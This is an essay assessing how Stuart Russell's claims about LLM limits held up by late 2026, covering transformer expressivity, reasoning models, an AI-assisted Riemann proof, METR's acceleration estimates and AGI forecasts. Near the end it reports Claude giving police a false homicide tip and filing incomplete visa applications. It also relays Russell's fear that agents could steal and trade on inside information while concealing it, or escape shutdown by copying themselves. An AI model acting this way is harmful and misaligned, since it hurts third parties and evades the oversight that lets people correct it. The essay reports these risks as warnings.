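In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. The transformer is the network design behind LLMs, and a chain of thought is the series of written steps. Almost all known results place transformers without written steps within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of units that can count. Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to the summary of this result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a transformer that can also write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

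A transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the number of steps it can take. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual way to prove this, in which the transformer writes down the machine's state and memory and updates them one step at a time. Computer scientists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on a single pass is partly conjecture.

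Another group reached a similar conclusion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). In some problems, each step depends on the one before, and a network that answers in a single pass would need more layers as the chain grows. A network with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems if it writes out the steps.

Engineers can also build the loop into the network by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can do any deterministic calculation that can be done with written steps, using as many loops as there are steps, and can sometimes do more. A looped transformer is still a trained neural network, but it is not a feedforward circuit.

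These theorems are about what a transformer could do with the right parameters. They do not show that training will find those parameters, just as the existence of a compact adding circuit does not show that an LLM has learned one.

### Russell's answer on reasoning models

Russell addressed the rise of reasoning models in an interview with Suri, published in *AI Futures* on 5 February 2026 as "Beyond the AI Hype". He said people had first claimed that scaling LLMs would be sufficient. When the returns diminished, they made the same claim about scaling reasoning models, which means spending more computing power on exploring possible lines of reasoning. Stellar Moments quotes him as saying of both claims, "No, that's not correct."

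If Russell's reason is that programs can express more than circuits, it does not answer the theoretical objection, because that difference applies only to a single pass through the network. A model that can write out unlimited steps can in principle compute anything a program can. Many LLMs can also write a program and have a computer run it, which solves the addition problem for numbers of any practical length.

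Russell's argument is stronger as a claim about learning than as a claim about expressive power. A feedforward network still chooses every step that a reasoning model writes, so a gap in what the network has learned can make a long chain of reasoning go wrong. KataGo lost most of its games even when it examined ten million positions per move, because it used the same flawed network to evaluate all of them. A reasoning model has more ways to recover, since it can try another method or test its answer against something outside itself. How often it does so depends on its training, so a theorem about expressive power can't settle the question.

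The objection about data also still applies in part. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary LLM that needs just as much text, and writing out steps does not reduce that need. It does allow the model to train on problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress depends less on the supply of human writing. Mathematics and programming offer an almost unlimited number of such problems. The kind of planning Russell considers missing, such as how to run a company or a laboratory for ten years, is much harder to check.

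## How Russell's predictions compare with what happened

By December 2026, enough had happened to check most of Russell's claims about the limits of LLMs. In his Senate testimony of July 2023 he listed specific weaknesses, and in 2025 and early 2026 he added several judgements about the pace of progress. Some of these statements are now out of date, while others are still true in a narrow sense or give no date by which they could be proved wrong.

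| Russell's statement | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs have no memory except the text in front of them | July 2023 | True of a bare model, but agents can keep files and notes |
| They cannot deliberate at length before answering | July 2023 | No longer true |
| They have difficulty with complex plans | July 2023 | No longer true in mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
| They cannot add long numbers correctly | July 2023 | No longer a practical limit |
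| High-quality text is running out | July 2023 | Probably right, but progress sped up anyway |
| Nobody has the beginning of an idea how an LLM could match LIGO | July 2023 | Out of date for the theory, untested for the construction |
| AGI needs several more breakthroughs, three of which he named | July 2023 | Partial progress on two of the three |
| Gains since GPT-4 are "incremental and expensive" | 2025 | No longer a fair description of the gains |
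| LLMs may have reached a plateau | December 2025 | Wrong |
| There is a 75 per cent chance that the AI bubble will burst | December 2025 | It has not burst, but he gave no date |
| Gains from AI in coding might be illusory | February 2026 | The evidence is divided |

### The weaknesses Russell listed in 2023

Russell told the senators that LLMs were "unsuited for an extended existence" because they kept only the text in the context window, which is the text a model can take in at once. This is still true of an LLM on its own, because using it does not change its parameters. Developers get around the limit by connecting the model to ordinary software, so that an agent can save notes and partial results in files and read them later.

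Reasoning models removed the second weakness, and models can do long addition by writing out the steps or a short program. Russell had attributed the trouble with complex plans to poor memory and a lack of deliberation, so one would expect planning to improve once developers had fixed those problems.

AI improved a great deal at mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use these points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean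 code than people have ever written.

Russell worries that neural networks can look superhuman and still have hidden gaps, as the Go programs did. Checking would have exposed a gap in this proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the reasoning. The communities certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

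Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof is weak evidence of what an LLM can plan without an expert's help. The proof was the last of several results. Williams recounts that in May OpenAI announced the first solution by an LLM to a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

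These results are also relevant to LIGO, Russell's example of something far beyond LLMs. The Riemann hypothesis had a similar reputation in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prized such problems because a solution was likely to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If "not even the beginning of an idea" refers to building on centuries of theory, it is therefore out of date. But LIGO was also a feat of engineering and organisation, and a proof is little evidence of whether an LLM could get an enormous instrument built and working.

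Russell was probably right that good text was running short. In December 2025 he told Whitworth, "We've used up all the high-quality text in the universe." But he was wrong to treat the shortage as a reason to expect a plateau, because reasoning models can also learn from problems with answers that a computer can check.

His Senate testimony was more careful on this point than some of his later remarks and, read in full, gave no reason to think the weaknesses were permanent. Right after listing them, Russell wrote that "complacency is not advisable", because many research groups were looking for ways around them. He mentioned Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn GPT-4 into an agent, and Google's plan to combine LLMs with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, who said that planning, reasoning and memory were missing, that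 Google DeepMind was working hard on them, and that the chatbots of 2023 would look trivial in a couple of years.

### The three missing breakthroughs

The first breakthrough Russell asked for was a design that "necessarily leads to a consistent internal world model". The Riemann proof is consistent over 17 million lines because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. No comparable software checks what an LLM says about a patient's medical history or the layout of a city. Training may have made models more consistent, but Russell wanted the design to guarantee consistency, and the proof is not evidence that an LLM's design does.

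He also wanted "a truly cumulative approach to learning and discovery". The proof builds directly on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean, so an LLM can now help add to an existing body of knowledge. But the model does not gain knowledge from this unless its developers retrain it. Mathematicians also need to understand a result before they can build on its ideas, and Williams reports that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell what it offers to other areas.

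Planning over long periods is harder to judge. A proof of that size needs many intermediate goals, and Russell had said in 2018 that machines could not construct such goals for themselves. But Lean checks whether each step is valid almost at once, while someone running a laboratory may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. No result from 2026 shows an LLM coping with such a delay.

### Whether progress reached a plateau

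Russell said in 2025 that gains since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and that December he said LLMs "may have reached pretty much the plateau". The best evidence against him comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and studies their effects. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

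Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests.

The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot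 fully check the conclusion.

Even so, the figures don't support a plateau. They are multiples of the earlier rate, so 1 means that progress continued as before, and a plateau would be close to 0. The lowest estimate, 1.1, is still slightly faster than before. The faster period also began about two months before Russell spoke to Whitworth. Russell had no access to Anthropic's internal data and he did say "may", but he suggested that progress had stalled when it was probably speeding up.

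"Incremental and expensive" is easier to defend for the two years after GPT-4, which mostly came before the acceleration. The expense is not in dispute. Stellar Moments reports that Russell estimates AI investment at around $3 trillion for 2026 to 2028.

### Coding gains and the bubble

Russell said on the *AI Futures* podcast in February 2026 that independent studies suggested the gains from AI in software engineering "might be illusory". He argued that programmers lose the time they save because they have to check the AI's code and fix its errors.

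Some later evidence supports him. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, summarises a study that Ars Technica reported in October 2026. The study found that AI agents helped programmers produce more code but not more finished software, because people had to review all the code and could not keep up. In a forum comment (*wunan's shortform*), wunan cites an earlier METR study which found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work, and doubts a survey in which heavy users reported a median gain of two times.

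METR's work at Anthropic is evidence on the other side. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration there, though it called this judgement very uncertain and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Both findings could be true, because an AI laboratory can try a new training method as soon as the code runs and soon learn from a test score whether it worked, whereas a bank has to review new software before customers can use it. Russell's doubt may still be justified for many ordinary companies, but it fits AI laboratories poorly.

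Russell's bubble forecast gave a 75 per cent chance and no deadline, so one year's events cannot prove it wrong. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than a reader of his interviews might have expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Growth in early 2026 was equivalent to 8 times over a full year. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share increased.

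In October, however, AI Forecast Ledger noted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion lower than earlier projections. Russell's argument also depends on profit, and revenue can multiply for years without covering investment on the scale he describes. He made an exception for major breakthroughs, which could save investors from losses. If AI is speeding up the search for such breakthroughs, they are more likely than they seemed when he made the forecast.

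### Do reasoning models count as scaling?

Whether Russell was right about scaling depends partly on what counts as scaling. In February 2026 he treated reasoning models as a continuation of it. That fairly describes how people use the models, but it leaves out their training, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers as well as for predicting text.

In 2023, Russell took a different view of what counts as more than a bigger LLM, presenting the combination of LLMs with reinforcement learning as a possible way to overcome their weaknesses. By that standard, reasoning models and agents with access to files and software tools are both more than bigger LLMs.

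Russell's predictions face some difficulty whether reasoning models count as scaling or as something new. If they are only scaling, then scaling has led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its limits are much further away than he suggested. If they are something new, his claim about scaling alone still holds, but researchers supplied part of what was missing quickly and without a great conceptual leap. Reinforcement learning is one of the oldest ideas in the field. In his testimony, Russell traced it to a draughts program that beat its creator and appeared on television in 1956.

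The 2023 version is better, because rewarding correct answers changes what a model learns from. METR's findings also fit it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Something else must have contributed, such as better methods or the help of AI itself.

Russell also wrote in 2023 that "core ideas" for all three breakthroughs already existed, mostly outside deep learning, and that nobody had yet combined them into a whole. Researchers have since combined some of them with LLMs, much as he described. He was right that LLMs needed additions, but this turned out to be a weak reason to expect a long wait, because a missing piece may take decades to invent or may have been in textbooks since the 1950s.

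### Do these results amount to general-purpose AI?

They do not under Russell's definition, which requires machines to match people in every relevant dimension. He testified that, with the help of robots, such a system could organise tasks such as building bridges, cooking dinner for a hundred guests, separating paper from plastic, running an election and teaching a child to read. A proof in number theory is not evidence that a machine can do any of these.

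People disagree about how far the mathematical ability extends. Williams says it might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects it to go further. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that the same methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

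Even if Yudkowsky is right, many kinds of work are hard or slow to test. Experiments do test scientific ideas, but cells take days to grow and instruments take years to build. A model cannot learn from millions of quick attempts at a new detector, as it can with a proof.

Learning from a few examples may also still be a weakness, and the mathematical results do not show otherwise. But Russell's definition is about what a machine can do, not how it learned to do it, so the weakness counts against a system mainly where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the first weeks of an unusual job.

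Agents also make mistakes that most office workers would not. AI Forecast Ledger describes an October 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude, during tests and internal use, had given police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and had submitted incomplete visa applications through a US government website. Six weeks later, an Anthropic model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

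Russell discussed the abilities of agents in the ERR interview published on 8 November, twelve days before the proof. The Daily Baltic summary reports his fear that agents could steal inside information and trade on it, possibly causing a global economic crash. He said agents had so far been naive about hiding such theft but might get better at it. He also called for a shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, erase or escape by copying itself. The summary quotes no view on scaling, but these concerns suggest that he did not expect agents to stay as clumsy as they were.

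### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the remaining gaps could close very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI ones. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

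METR's assessment influenced the group most. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times. The group then used several methods to estimate when AI could take over the research completely. Tracking the improvement in models' research taste, their sense of which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI already handles gives late 2027, while employees' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's full simulation gives a median of February 2027 among the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

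This is a serious challenge to Russell's position because, on this view, AGI may need new ideas but machines will help find them. AI would then work on the breakthroughs he lists as missing. He has always said that such ideas could arrive without warning.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of them rely on evidence from Anthropic. METR's 80 per cent figure is a guess, and most of METR's data concerns tasks with clear answers. Choosing a promising research direction is a different kind of task, and an extrapolation cannot show that a missing idea will be found by the forecast date. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. They admit they have no firm explanation for the error. Their forecast of expert-level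 AI is also partly about office work, since they describe the same milestone as the automation of all white-collar work. That would not cover Russell's examples of bridges and dinners.

### Other forecasters

Many others also expected too little progress, and next to their forecasts Russell's remark about LIGO looks like an ordinary mistake for an expert. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10 per cent chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters were still predicting 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis a week before the proof.

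The forecasters most optimistic about AI's abilities had made the opposite error, expecting progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent. By November the AI Futures Project calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

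Their record is easier to judge than Russell's because they publish dates and revisit them every few months. Russell has named no year for AGI, so nobody can say he missed it. The testable part of his record is his statements about what LLMs could not do, and those from 2025 and 2026 have proved less accurate than the ones he gave the Senate in 2023.
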